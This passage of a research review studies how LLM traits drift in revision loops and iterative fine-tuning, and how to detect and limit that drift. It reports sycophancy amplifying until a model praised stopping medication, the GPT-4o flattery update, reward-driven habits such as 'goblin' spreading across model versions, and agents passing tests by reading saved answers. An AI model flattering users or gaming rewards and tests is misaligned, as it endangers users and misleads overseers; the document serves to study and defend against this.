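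The models' opinions did not become steadily more extreme. After every turn, each model filled in a questionnaire that placed its view on a scale from 1 to 5. When two copies of a model held a neutral discussion, their views levelled off at a position typical of that model. This position was more supportive for Grok 4.1 and below the midpoint for Claude Haiku. In debates between different models, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards the middle, while Grok stayed strongly supportive.

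### Separating the transcript from the model

On this evidence, the growth in these conversations mostly happens before they reach an end state. Gratitude and spiritual language build up over the early turns, and later messages become shorter, repeat themselves or vary a fixed formula. A count of words or emoji can keep rising after that because every repetition adds to it, which may be why one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Most of these conversations stopped at about 30 turns per speaker, so whether the end state lasts for hundreds of turns is unknown.

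It is harder to say how much of the change comes from the transcript. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that a transcript can have a large effect even when the model stays the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions of a survey about its view of the world when given the survey alone, but declined all 42 when the input also included one of its own 60-message conversations. In the other models, a finished conversation changed more of the survey answers than its opening prompt did alone. But these comparisons test how a complete transcript affects a new task, so they don't show whether each further message strengthens the next.

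To test whether the accumulated text pushes the model further, researchers could stop conversations at several points, such as after 10, 20 and 40 messages, and have the model write the next reply under three conditions: seeing the whole transcript, only the last message, or the last message preceded by an unrelated conversation of the same length. If the whole transcript produced a more intense reply than the last message alone, and adding the unrelated conversation did not, the accumulated text would be pushing the model further. If all three produced similar replies, the model's response to a single message would be enough to keep the loop going.

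The researchers would also need to swap transcripts between models. GPT-4.1 nano could continue a conversation that two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had begun, and Sonnet could continue one of nano's. If nano kept writing in the spiritual style, the text would be enough to sustain it. If nano returned to practical matters while Sonnet turned spiritual again from nano's transcript, the end state would depend mainly on the model. Each continuation would need several repeats, because identical loops often diverge by chance. Judges who don't know which condition produced each reply could compare replies in pairs, which would avoid a maximum score that could hide further growth.

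## Does training on the outputs make the drift compound?

Training a model on its outputs makes its habits outlast any one conversation. It also weakens the argument that a loop must settle, because that argument assumed a fixed update rule F, and each round of training replaces F. In principle the argument still applies to the sequence of models, since the training procedure stays the same and weights stored with limited precision allow only finitely many models. But for a model with 4 billion weights of 16 bits each, the number of possible models has about 19 billion digits, compared with 42,000 digits for the number of possible responses in the earlier example. The cap on response length still applies, but the argument no longer gives a useful reason to expect the model itself to stop changing.

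The update rule stays fixed only if every round retrains the original model instead of continuing from the last one. In each round, the model is then trained on the current dataset and used to write the next one, so a whole dataset takes the place of the single draft in self-revision.

### Lost variety and a political leaning

Researchers first worried about what such training would remove. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in performance that comes from training successive models on more and more generated data, and calls it inevitable when no real data remain. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts that Shumailov and colleagues found that rare events vanish and the model's behaviour narrows. If a model mentions a rare disease in one document per 1,000 and writes 1,000 documents for its successor, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that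 none of them mentions the disease. In that case, nothing in later rounds would bring it back.

*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) tested whether drift compounds when models are trained on their own outputs, using logic expressions that a program can check. The outputs stayed correct but became less varied, and adding fresh data slowed this decline without stopping it. Concern about training on synthetic text has since narrowed. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one large round of training on the right mixture of natural and synthetic text could improve a model, although purely synthetic textbook-style text still produced signs of collapse.

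Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, tested whether a model's political slant grows when it is trained on its own outputs. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then had the model continue passages from those articles, trained the next generation on the results, and repeated the process. A classifier labelled 46.8% of the model's articles right-leaning before this training, 53.7% after training on the human articles, and 67.6% in generation 6, after which the share stabilised.

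The share of centrist articles stayed near 35%, so almost no left-leaning articles can have remained by generation 6, which may be why the rise stopped. Wang and colleagues also used deterministic decoding, which may have exaggerated a mild leaning, as always choosing the more likely language did in the two-language example. By generation 10 the text was largely incoherent, but bias also grew in some runs where countermeasures prevented this collapse in quality.

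### Seven traits and three ways of training

Roe and colleagues asked whether this happens with newer models, up to 70 billion parameters, and a wider range of traits. They studied seven:

- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone much like the spiritual end state in the previous section
- lucky, or superstitious optimism
- hopelessness
- sycophancy, or praising whatever the user proposes
- misanthropy
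- misalignment, which they introduced with examples of risky financial advice
- "NVIDIA bear", or pessimism about one company's shares, which they scored as general caution.

Each run began with a seed model, trained on a small set of examples of one trait, and each later cycle used text from the latest model to train the next. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. If s(M_j) is the trait score after j cycles, a run counts as amplification when

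max over j ≥ 4 of [s(M_j) − s(M_seed)] ≥ 15

The score must be at least 15 points above the seed model's in some cycle from the fourth onwards. Roe and colleagues chose 15 points to stay above the noise in the judge's scores. A brief spike meets this rule as well as a lasting rise does, and a seed model that scores above 85 can't meet it.

The three training methods differ in what the model learns from:

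- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce its predecessor's answers to questions about work, health and other personal dilemmas.
- *Synthetic document fine-tuning* does the same with free-standing documents. The predecessor writes them from neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition". This imitates, on a tiny scale, how generated text on the web ends up in later training data.
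- *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the model favour one over the other. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, to represent users who consistently prefer newer versions.

### Copying rarely amplified a trait

In document training, 12 of 270 trials met the rule, or 4.4%. With Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment rose when each cycle used 30 documents, but held steady or decayed with 50. Training on answers was just as sensitive. The lucky trait amplified when the seed model had learned from 24 examples, and fell almost to zero by cycle 6 when it had learned from 26. Larger datasets mostly preserved traits. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, bliss stayed roughly level, and in another set of runs it lasted for 20 cycles without growing. (The study's title calls iterative finetuning "mostly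 idempotent", meaning that repeating it has no further effect.)

Roe and colleagues then used new random seeds to repeat some of the training-on-answers setups that had amplified a trait. The trait amplified again in 43 of 170 repeats that kept the same seed model, but in only 1 of 170 that also retrained the seed model. Hopelessness accounts for 36 of the 43, and the other traits amplified in only 7 of 110 repeats with the same seed model. The 1 of 170 result is less informative than it looks. Two extra examples could take hopelessness from barely present to common, so many retrained seed models never acquired the trait and had nothing to amplify.

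Roe and colleagues tested preference training on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and got a very different result when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model. The table compares the methods.

| | Restart from the original each cycle | Continue from the last model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Rare (12 of 270 document trials) | None in document training; hopelessness amplified in some runs on answers, much as with restarts |
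| Preference training | Mostly none | Reliable for lucky and bliss, moderate for misanthropy, minimal for misalignment |

So carrying the weights over was not enough by itself, and neither was preference training. The reliable growth came from combining them.

### Why the combination compounds

Roe and colleagues explain that training a model to copy outputs loses a little each round, while training it to prefer the newest model's answers to the original's keeps pushing it in the same direction. The starting point also matters a lot.

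Let m be the number of points by which the current model's trait score exceeds the original's. If copying recovers a fraction r of this difference, then

m(t+1) = r·m(t)

With r at 0.9, about 35% of the trait remains after ten cycles, and with r at 1 it persists unchanged.

In preference training, the preferred and rejected answers differ by m on average. Suppose that one cycle moves the model k·m points towards the preferred answers. A model that restarts from the original begins at zero, and one that continues begins at m(t):

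- restarting: m(t+1) = k·m(t)
- continuing: m(t+1) = m(t) + k·m(t) = (1 + k)·m(t)

If k is 0.3 and the difference starts at 5 points, restarting reduces it to 1.5 points after one cycle and 0.45 after two. Continuing raises it to 6.5 points after one cycle, 8.5 after two and 69 after ten. Continued training amplifies a trait for any positive k, at least until the score nears its maximum, while restarted training amplifies it only if k is above 1. The early increases are small, which fits the experiments, where models from the first few cycles often scored close to the original.

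DPO also penalises a model for moving too far from a reference model, but this didn't prevent the growth. In the continued runs, the reference was the model from the previous cycle, so the penalty limited how far the model moved in each cycle but not how far it moved in total.

The decay under copying may also have occurred because Roe and colleagues implanted the traits, which makes it less reassuring. GPT-2, by contrast, already had its political leaning. In the theory of iterated learning described earlier, a chain of learners moves back towards what they all believed at the start. A chain that restarts from the original model could therefore lose an implanted trait and still strengthen a leaning the original already had. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* applies this theory to language models, and Roe and colleagues cite it for a proof that existing biases amplify.

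### Incoherence as a brake

When copying amplified a trait, it usually damaged the text. In one run, the final model scored close to the maximum for "lucky", but its answers were mostly repeated emoji. When copying amplified hopelessness, the answers became repeated apologies. Coherence scores fell much less with continued preference training, although sentences had become very short by cycle 4 in the example Roe and colleagues examined.

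They also estimated how many plausible next tokens the model was choosing among. In the lucky runs, this number rose along with the trait, so the model was not just repeating a stock phrase. The number dropped sharply only in the three runs where coherence broke down.

Roe and colleagues see the loss of coherence as a natural limit on the drift, since nobody is likely to keep using a model that answers in strings of emoji. But this limit depends on people noticing the damage and deciding to stop the training. In one exception among their own results, when sycophancy amplified under copying, the answers became repetitive but stayed fluent on the surface, and they praised plans such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. A tendency to overstate certainty would be at least as hard to spot, because a report that presents every finding as definite can still read well.

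### Biases that grow while the text stays readable

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested a subtler trait, the association of occupations with men or women. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies, evenly divided among 28 professions. The model then completed biographies from their first 30 tokens, and these completed biographies became the next round's training data. In the main test, the model read a real biography and chose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. The gap below measures how unequally it recognised the professions of men and women. MMLU is an exam covering many subjects, on which guessing scores 25%.

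| Round | Gap, continuing | MMLU, continuing | Gap, restarting | MMLU, restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 17.5 | 42.2% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 17.4 | 40.3% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 14.2 | 39.9% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 18.3 | 39.3% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 17.9 | 39.1% |

In the first round, the gap widened while the exam score barely moved, so the score would not have revealed the change. By round 5 of continued training, the model's margin over guessing had fallen by more than half, which anyone who ran the exam would have noticed. With restarts, the gap jumped in the first round and then showed no clear trend, which looks more like a one-time shift than compounding.

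Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting partly reduces the problem, but their results are less clear for biographies that the model wrote in full after seeing three human examples. With continued training, the gap widened to 18.8 by round 2, then shrank to 13.5 as the exam score fell to the level of guessing. With restarts, the model kept more of its ability and ended with a gap of 18.9. Restarting can apparently preserve a bias by preventing the collapse in ability that would otherwise disrupt it.

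A bias can also grow while quality improves. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI". Given two similar answers, the judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without the word 79.4% of the time. But preference training rewarded the better answers, so it also reinforced the word. The share of answers that contained it rose from 19% to almost 100%, while the answers also won more comparisons against the original model's.

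Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training creates such links between quality and bias. When they repeatedly collected new preferences from the improved models, restarting from the initial model each time, the bias grew much more slowly by the fifth iteration. Both answers in most new pairs now contained "AI", so choosing between them no longer rewarded the word. Quality also improved more slowly.

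In the main preference experiment by Roe and colleagues, the rejected answers always came from the original model, so the two answers in a pair could never become alike in this way. Real users usually compare answers from more similar models. But the lucky trait also grew when the rejected answers came from a model only one cycle older than the one that wrote the preferred answers.

### User feedback and production models

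*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a condition under which feedback makes a model more agreeable. Suppose that a share p of its answers endorse the user's belief, and that these answers earn g more reward on average than the rest. To a first approximation, a small amount of training changes p in proportion to

p·(1 − p)·g

Agreement rises whenever g is positive. While p is below 50%, each rise makes the next push larger, so a constant preference for agreement can produce accelerating growth, which then slows as p approaches 100%.

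Users' tastes may change as well. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which users choose among a model's outputs, the choices train the next model, and the users gradually come to prefer what the model produces. If the model trains on no other data, any type of output that starts with a large enough advantage eventually displaces all the others. If every round includes enough reference data, the loop reaches the same mixture of outputs from any starting point. Experiments with GPT-2 and image generators support the analysis. The growth is again towards a limit.

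Some evidence comes from a much larger system, GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025 using, among other changes, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the ratings probably contributed. Automatic tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Incoherence did not limit the effect here, but a single update can't show whether the effect would have compounded.

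OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. By GPT-5.4, the company had traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with that personality as without it. A reward meant to encourage the personality had scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

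The habit spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, and OpenAI found many examples of it in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward makes the words more common, and generated answers containing them then become training examples. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, though the text remained coherent throughout.

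This is the closest case to compounding in production models, but it isn't a controlled test. The reward could have raised the number of goblins even if no model had trained on an earlier model's answers, and the investigation doesn't separate the two causes. Developers do reuse such answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes preparing a model for agent tasks with examples from an earlier version, filtered for correctness and quality. A correctness filter wouldn't remove a correct answer that mentions a goblin.

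### What would settle the matter

A convincing test needs a large model, real user preferences and several training cycles, so few outside researchers could run one. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated user feedback because they could not access companies' preference data. They found that one kind of bias increased while another decreased.

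A developer could train copies of one model for eight or more cycles, with some copies restarting from the original model each cycle and others continuing from the previous one. Half of the copies in each group would learn from users' real choices, and half from the same pairs with the preferred answer picked at random. The random choices would show how much drift comes from the training process itself. In some runs, the developer would also keep earlier models' answers out of the supervised training data, to separate the effect of reusing those answers from the effect of rewards.

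The traits tested should include both implanted ones and tendencies the model already has, such as agreeing with a mistaken user or overstating certainty. Judges who don't know which cycle an answer came from would compare it with the original model's answer to the same prompt. They would also need to compare answers from later cycles with one another, because the share judged firmer than the original can level off while certainty keeps rising.

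If a trait kept growing by steps that didn't shrink, and did so only in the continued runs with real choices, user preferences would be compounding it. If the steps shrank as the answers in each pair became alike, the loop would be settling, as it began to do for Hahm and colleagues. If existing leanings grew even with restarts while implanted traits faded, the reassuring results for copying would apply mainly to implanted traits.

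## How drift can be noticed and limited

People who run a revision loop usually can't retrain the model, but they can decide when the loop stops, what carries over from one round to the next, and who checks the result. The easiest option would be to let the model determine when the loop stops.

### Which models stop by themselves

Stroganov tested this in 54 runs in which models rewrote their own system prompts. Each of six models received each of three instructions three times. One instruction set no goal, one asked for a happier version of the model, and one asked for a better version and let the model decide what "better" meant. All three allowed the model to stop. The table shows how many runs ended because the model declared itself finished.

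| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Total | Average number of versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 | 18.0 |

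The two Claude models stopped in every run and GPT-4o in 11%, and Stroganov concludes that stopping depends mainly on the model. But the instruction mattered a lot for the non-Claude models, which stopped in 9 of 12 runs with no goal, 3 of 12 when the goal was happiness, and 1 of 12 when the goal was to be better. Like the moving target in the section on instructions, "better" always leaves another step to take. The samples are small, and Grok-4's three "better" runs ended at 18 or 19 versions because they hit a technical limit.

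The Claude models also discarded more of their own drafts. Opus 4.5 saved only 28% of the prompts it drafted, while GPT-4o saved 96%. But Gemini-3 Pro discarded 44% of its drafts and still rarely stopped, so discarding drafts isn't enough to make a model stop.

### 101 versions of one prompt

Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's "better" runs continue to 101 versions. The prompt grew over roughly the first ten, then mostly stayed between 200 and 300 words, but its wording kept changing. In GPT-4o's runs under this instruction, about 30% of the distinct words in a typical new version had not appeared in the previous one. Version 50 kept the eight-part structure of version 49 but replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic", a change GPT-4o described as a "remarkable evolution".

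Other models' prompts did get longer. When the goal was happiness, GPT-5.1 kept adding permissions, such as "It is okay to plainly like how you work", and its prompts grew from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800. Grok-4 made tiny additions under the "better" instruction, in one version adding only the words "health literacy".

To find out whether the changes were improvements, Stroganov had five of the models answer their own test questions again, once with the old prompt and once with the new one. Each model, still using the old prompt, then chose the better of its two answers without knowing which prompt had produced which. It saw each pair in both orders, and only consistent choices counted.

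| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the Claude models' wins came from their first prompt, which was compared with no prompt. The six comparisons of their later changes split evenly. GPT-5.1 more often chose the old prompt, which produced shorter, more concrete answers.

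GPT-4o's row is harder to interpret because its choice flipped in all 20 comparisons when the order was reversed. A judge guessing at random would flip only about half the time, so GPT-4o was apparently choosing by position, and such a judge could miss a real improvement. Using an external judge would have been a better test.

The values the models wrote into their prompts were fairly stable. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, although 22 of the 54 runs at some point dropped words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. These are stated values, and Stroganov didn't test whether the models behaved more or less honestly under the later prompts.

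A model's decision to stop revising doesn't show that the work is good. Claude Opus 4.5 ended one run after it found no clear failures in 19 scenarios it had chosen itself. In *RefineBench*, most models stopped while most of their answers were still failing.

### What to measure

Someone who can't rely on the model to stop at the right time can track four things:

| Measurement | What it can detect | What it can miss |
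|---|---|---|
| Change since the last round | Whether the text is settling | Small changes that add up |
| Distance from the original | How far the changes have added up | Whether they are improvements |
| The property of concern, such as certainty | Drift in that property | Drift in any other property |
| Gap between the loop's judge and an external one | Scores that overstate quality | Mistakes that both judges make |

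The stopping rule in Wu and colleagues' study of abstracts uses only the first of these. Revision stops once two rounds in a row each change less than 2% of the text and the word count by less than 3%.

Suppose a medical summary has 1,000 characters and 150 words, and one round changes "the shadow may be a tumour" to "the shadow is a tumour". Replacing "may be" with "is" takes six character edits, or 0.6% of the text, and shortens the summary by one word, or 0.7%. The round passes, and would pass even with three changes of this kind, which come to 1.8% of the characters and 2% of the words. Two such rounds could remove six qualifications, and the summary would then count as settled under the rule.

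Measuring each version's distance from the original helps reveal gradual drift. If ten rounds each alter 1.5% of a text, each change looks minor, but the last version could differ from the first by about 15%. If many different texts all change in the same direction, the model's tendencies are a more likely cause than the needs of each text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares people's revisions of their own argumentative essays with revisions GPT-5 mini made to the same essays using expert feedback. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the human revisions moved short distances in various directions. The model's revisions moved further and mostly in the same direction, even when it was told to make minimal edits.

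### Judges can overlook a changed word

A change in a claim's certainty is hard to spot once a model has reworded the text around it. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) took 80 passages and changed the strength or precision of one claim in each, for example from "some streams" to "all streams". In a second version, a model reworded the rest of the passage but left the altered sentence unchanged. Four judges then decided whether each version preserved the meaning of the original. The table shows how many versions they approved, though they should have rejected all of them.

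| Judge | One claim changed | Rest reworded too | Reworded, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The judges' checklist included every factual claim, qualification, negation and frequency word. Without it, a judge could identify a change and still approve it. DeepSeek classified one shift from "often" to "always" as minor and approved it.

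The checklist may look more effective than it is. A review of 24 reworded passages found that 20 might contain other changes of meaning, so the judges could have rejected some passages for those changes instead. Kaliutau also didn't test whether the checklist makes judges reject good paraphrases. The only acceptable versions in the experiment differed from the original by a heading, and GLM rejected 10% of those when it had the checklist.

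A text revised several times is more like the reworded passages than the ones with a single change. Showing the judge each original sentence beside its latest version is therefore safer than asking whether the two whole documents mean the same thing.

### Checking the loop's own score

Hu and Tang tested a way to estimate how much a loop's reported gain exceeds its real gain. They scored the starting instruction and a late one on 64 items that the loop had never used to choose between versions. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 20-round loop with four candidates and 16 test items already uses. The check removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 percentage points. That error is still as large as many of the gains, and detecting an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred items.

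A test can also include a case that no honest attempt could pass. Wahi learned how useful this is by accident, when a faulty case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation. Agents that scored 100% had passed that case too, which showed that they were reading saved answers.

### A fixed number of rounds

The simplest way to limit drift is to cap the number of rounds. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) had three models optimise programs for 50 tasks over ten rounds, keeping the best version so far. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost kept rising steadily, by between a quarter of a cent and one cent per round.

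They also worked out when another round is worth paying for. Let x be the best score so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, let β be the value of a perfect score, and let c be the cost of a round. One more round is worthwhile if

β · (expected gain at x) > c

The score can't fall, because the loop keeps its best version, and the expected gain shrinks as the score rises. Once a round isn't worth its cost, no later round will be either, so the best policy is to stop when the score passes a threshold. If a perfect program is worth 50 cents and a round costs one cent, the loop should stop when the expected gain in score falls below 0.02. On the coding tasks, such policies were more cost-efficient than the stopping rules from earlier research. They depend on a trustworthy score, and the cost per round includes only money. Someone worried about drift could add its expected harm to that figure, which would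 stop the loop sooner.

A low limit on the number of rounds also reduces gradual buildup, such as the growing certainty in the radiology reports. But it can miss a late improvement, such as the large speedup in the fourth round of Woolf's puzzle program. Anthropic's guide to loops recommends combining a limit with a goal that a program can check, as in a request to raise a web page's performance score to 90 and "stop after 5 tries".

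An earlier version is sometimes better than the last one, so *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) treats when to stop and which earlier version to return as one problem, and uses repeated side-by-side tests to decide both.

### Returning to the original or starting afresh

If every round revises the original instead of the latest version, drift can't accumulate through the text, because each result is a first rewrite. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and the radiology reports, about 20% of sentences would become firmer after five rounds, rather than 40%. But in the scientific findings most of the change happened in the first round, so returning to the original would help little. Returning to the original also discards useful edits, unless the loop keeps a list of them to apply again. A compromise is to show the model both the original and the latest version, which uses more tokens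 and may not remove the drift completely.

A different remedy is to clear the conversation between rounds but keep the latest version of the work. The Anthropic engineer who built the design loops described earlier used such resets with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to stop work too early as its input filled up. Each new agent started with a written handover. The resets added tokens, delay and complexity, and a poor handover could omit something the next agent needed. Opus 4.5 largely lacked the tendency to stop early, so the engineer dropped the resets.

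Clearing the conversation can't remove drift that is already in the work. The agents in Orlanski and colleagues' experiment started each checkpoint without the earlier conversation, and their code still became more tangled. Experiments on contextual drag showed that even one wrong draft can mislead a model. Fresh context seems more useful for models acting as judges, since GPT-3.5's essay scores stayed close to those of human graders when it graded in new sessions.

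Several independent attempts at the original task can also replace a revision loop. For mathematics problems, a vote among such attempts did better than revision or debate. Essays have no common answer to vote on, so someone has to choose a draft, and a judge that prefers confident writing will choose a confident one. Belem and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using a judge that rejects drafts whose level of certainty differs from the original's. Haiku changed the certainty of a sentence 29% of the time when paraphrasing radiology reports. At that rate, three independent attempts would all change it only 2.4% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because some sentences are harder to paraphrase faithfully than others. The method also needs three times as many rewrites.

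### Checks that overrule the judge

Wahi's loops now use mechanical checks that a model can't overrule. A program rejects any change to an agent's instructions that

- adds too many examples
- makes too many edits
- tells the agent to read files or run commands
- breaks the required output format.

Only then does a model review the change, and the loop keeps it only if the pass rate on the training cases doesn't fall.

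Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds. Six reversed a drop in the pass rate, including one from 88.9% to 33.3%. The count also includes the placeholder instructions described earlier, but Wahi says elsewhere that a person found these after the loop had accepted them, so the checks may have caught fewer than 13. Wahi also did not compare the loop with similar loops that lacked the checks.

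Wahi also sets aside some cases that never guide the changes. In the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases the loop could learn from and by 10.5 points on the 19 set aside. Wahi takes the similar gains as evidence that the improvement was general, but a rise of 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two more passes.

For ordinary prose, a program could check that every number, date and drug dose in the original also appears in the revision. This takes little compute, but it would reject a correct conversion from grams to milligrams and miss a change from "may be" to "is".

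### Larger tests and stricter acceptance

A loop that accepts changes based on a small test can accept some that scored well by luck. The obvious remedies are a larger test or a stricter rule. In Hu and Tang's loops, increasing the test from 16 items to 256 raised the gain on separate questions in the question-sorting task from 13.7 to 24.2 points for a small Qwen model, and from 14.0 to 20.4 for a larger one. It made no clear difference in school mathematics. The larger test also requires 16 times as many evaluations, which may be more useful for finding more candidates. When Hu and Tang ran GEPA, an established program for improving instructions, with a fixed budget, the 16-item test allowed 91 candidates and the 256-item test allowed 9, but the final gains were similar.

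Stricter rules for accepting changes didn't help. One rule chose the best candidate on half of the test items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. On average, this scored 1.6 points lower than keeping whatever scored higher, a difference that could be chance. Requiring a statistically significant improvement was worse and lowered the two models' scores by 7.4 and 12.3 points on the question-sorting task. With so few items, a rule strict enough to exclude lucky changes also excludes many good ones.

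### Instructions to preserve certainty

Belem and colleagues tested three added instructions for models rewriting scientific findings: keep the meaning, don't add unsupported content, and don't change the certainty. With all three, the share of paraphrases that changed certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. For newspaper-style rewrites, it fell from 64.3% to 41.9%.

The instruction about certainty also balanced the direction of the changes, which may matter more in a loop. Without it, models made paraphrases firmer about 1.4 times as often as they made them more tentative, and the first two instructions left this ratio unchanged. Adding it brought the ratio to about 1. If that balance held in every round, average certainty would stop rising, although individual sentences would still become firmer or more tentative. Belem and colleagues tested the instructions only on single rewrites, and not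 on the radiology reports where certainty kept rising. The instructions take almost no effort to add, so they are worth including, but about 40% of the texts still changed.

Reducing randomness is a less reliable remedy. Wu and colleagues' abstracts settled sooner at temperature 0, but when Belem and colleagues had models always choose the most probable token, certainty changed 9–20% more often, mostly increasing. These results are compatible because always choosing the likeliest wording can make a text settle sooner and also exaggerate a slight preference for firm wording. Choosing the likeliest option exaggerated the learners' slight preference in the two-language example in the same way.

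### Feedback on complexity

Telling coding agents to avoid clutter made their code cleaner at the start but mostly didn't prevent the later rise in erosion, the share of a program's complexity that lies in its most complex functions. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) gave agents measurements as they worked. After each turn that changed the code, a tool listed any changed function with a cyclomatic complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify it.

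Frequent messages about quality might help on their own, so a control group received the same general instructions without measurements. The table shows the control group's erosion and the change the complexity reports produced on two benchmarks, SlopCodeBench (described earlier) and Commit0, in which agents rebuild existing Python libraries.

| Model | SlopCodeBench, control | Change with reports | Commit0, control | Change with reports |
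|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 | 0.311 | −0.266 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | −0.529 | 0.231 | −0.120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −0.428 | 0.251 | −0.123 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −0.045 | 0.122 | −0.070 |

On SlopCodeBench, the reports almost eliminated erosion, keeping it at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. For Haiku, the general instructions alone had already lowered erosion by 0.383, leaving little for the reports to remove. Reductions were smaller and less certain on a third benchmark, in which agents updated established projects.

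Much of the improvement came from dividing large functions into smaller ones. Suppose a function makes 20 decisions, which gives it a complexity of 21. Splitting it into four functions with five decisions each reduces the complexity of each function to 6, so none counts towards erosion, although the program still makes 20 decisions. To measure this effect, Chapados and colleagues merged functions that were used only once back into the code that called them. For the three models other than Haiku, only 8–18% of the difference in erosion remained on SlopCodeBench, and 3–46% on Commit0. Still, total branching fell by 14–21% on SlopCodeBench, so some of the simplification there was real. Smaller functions can also be easier to test.

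The reports had no detectable effect on whether the programs passed hidden tests, but the experiment can't rule out some harm. With reports on both complexity and test coverage, the average pass rate on SlopCodeBench was 1.7 points lower than in the control group, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to +0.1. Two ways of accounting for missing results made the drop larger and statistically significant. Reports on test coverage alone slightly increased erosion for three of the models on that benchmark, so feedback on one property can make another worse.

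### An illustrative plan for a medical summary

The plan below illustrates one way to combine several of these limits, though nobody has tested the combination. Suppose a hospital wants to make a 300-word summary easier for a patient to understand and allows up to ten rounds of revision. The summary makes 20 claims, eight of which express uncertainty.

1. Before the loop starts, a clinician lists the 20 claims, marks the eight uncertain ones, and records every number, dose and negation.
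2. In each round, a new session receives the original, the latest version and an instruction to make the text easier to read without changing the certainty of any claim. The system saves every version.
3. A program checks the numbers and doses and rejects any version that changes one. It also records the edit distance from the previous version and from the original.
4. A different model compares each claim with its original wording, using a checklist and judging each pair in both orders. If it finds a change in meaning or certainty, the system restores the original sentence.
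5. The loop stops after ten rounds, or after two consecutive rounds that meet the edit-distance rule and need no restored sentences.
6. An external judge rates how easy each version is to read. If two versions score about the same, the hospital keeps the earlier one, and the clinician reads it beside the original before the patient receives it.

Step 4 takes 40 comparisons per round, or 400 over ten rounds, and it will produce false alarms. An early version of Belem and colleagues' judge labelled 9 of 100 unchanged sentences as firmer. At that rate, a check of 20 claims would raise at least one false alarm in 85% of rounds (1 − 0.91²⁰). Rejecting the whole version after each false alarm would nearly halt the loop, so the plan restores single sentences instead. A false alarm then makes the text only slightly less readable, though frequent ones could keep the loop running until its ten-round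 limit.
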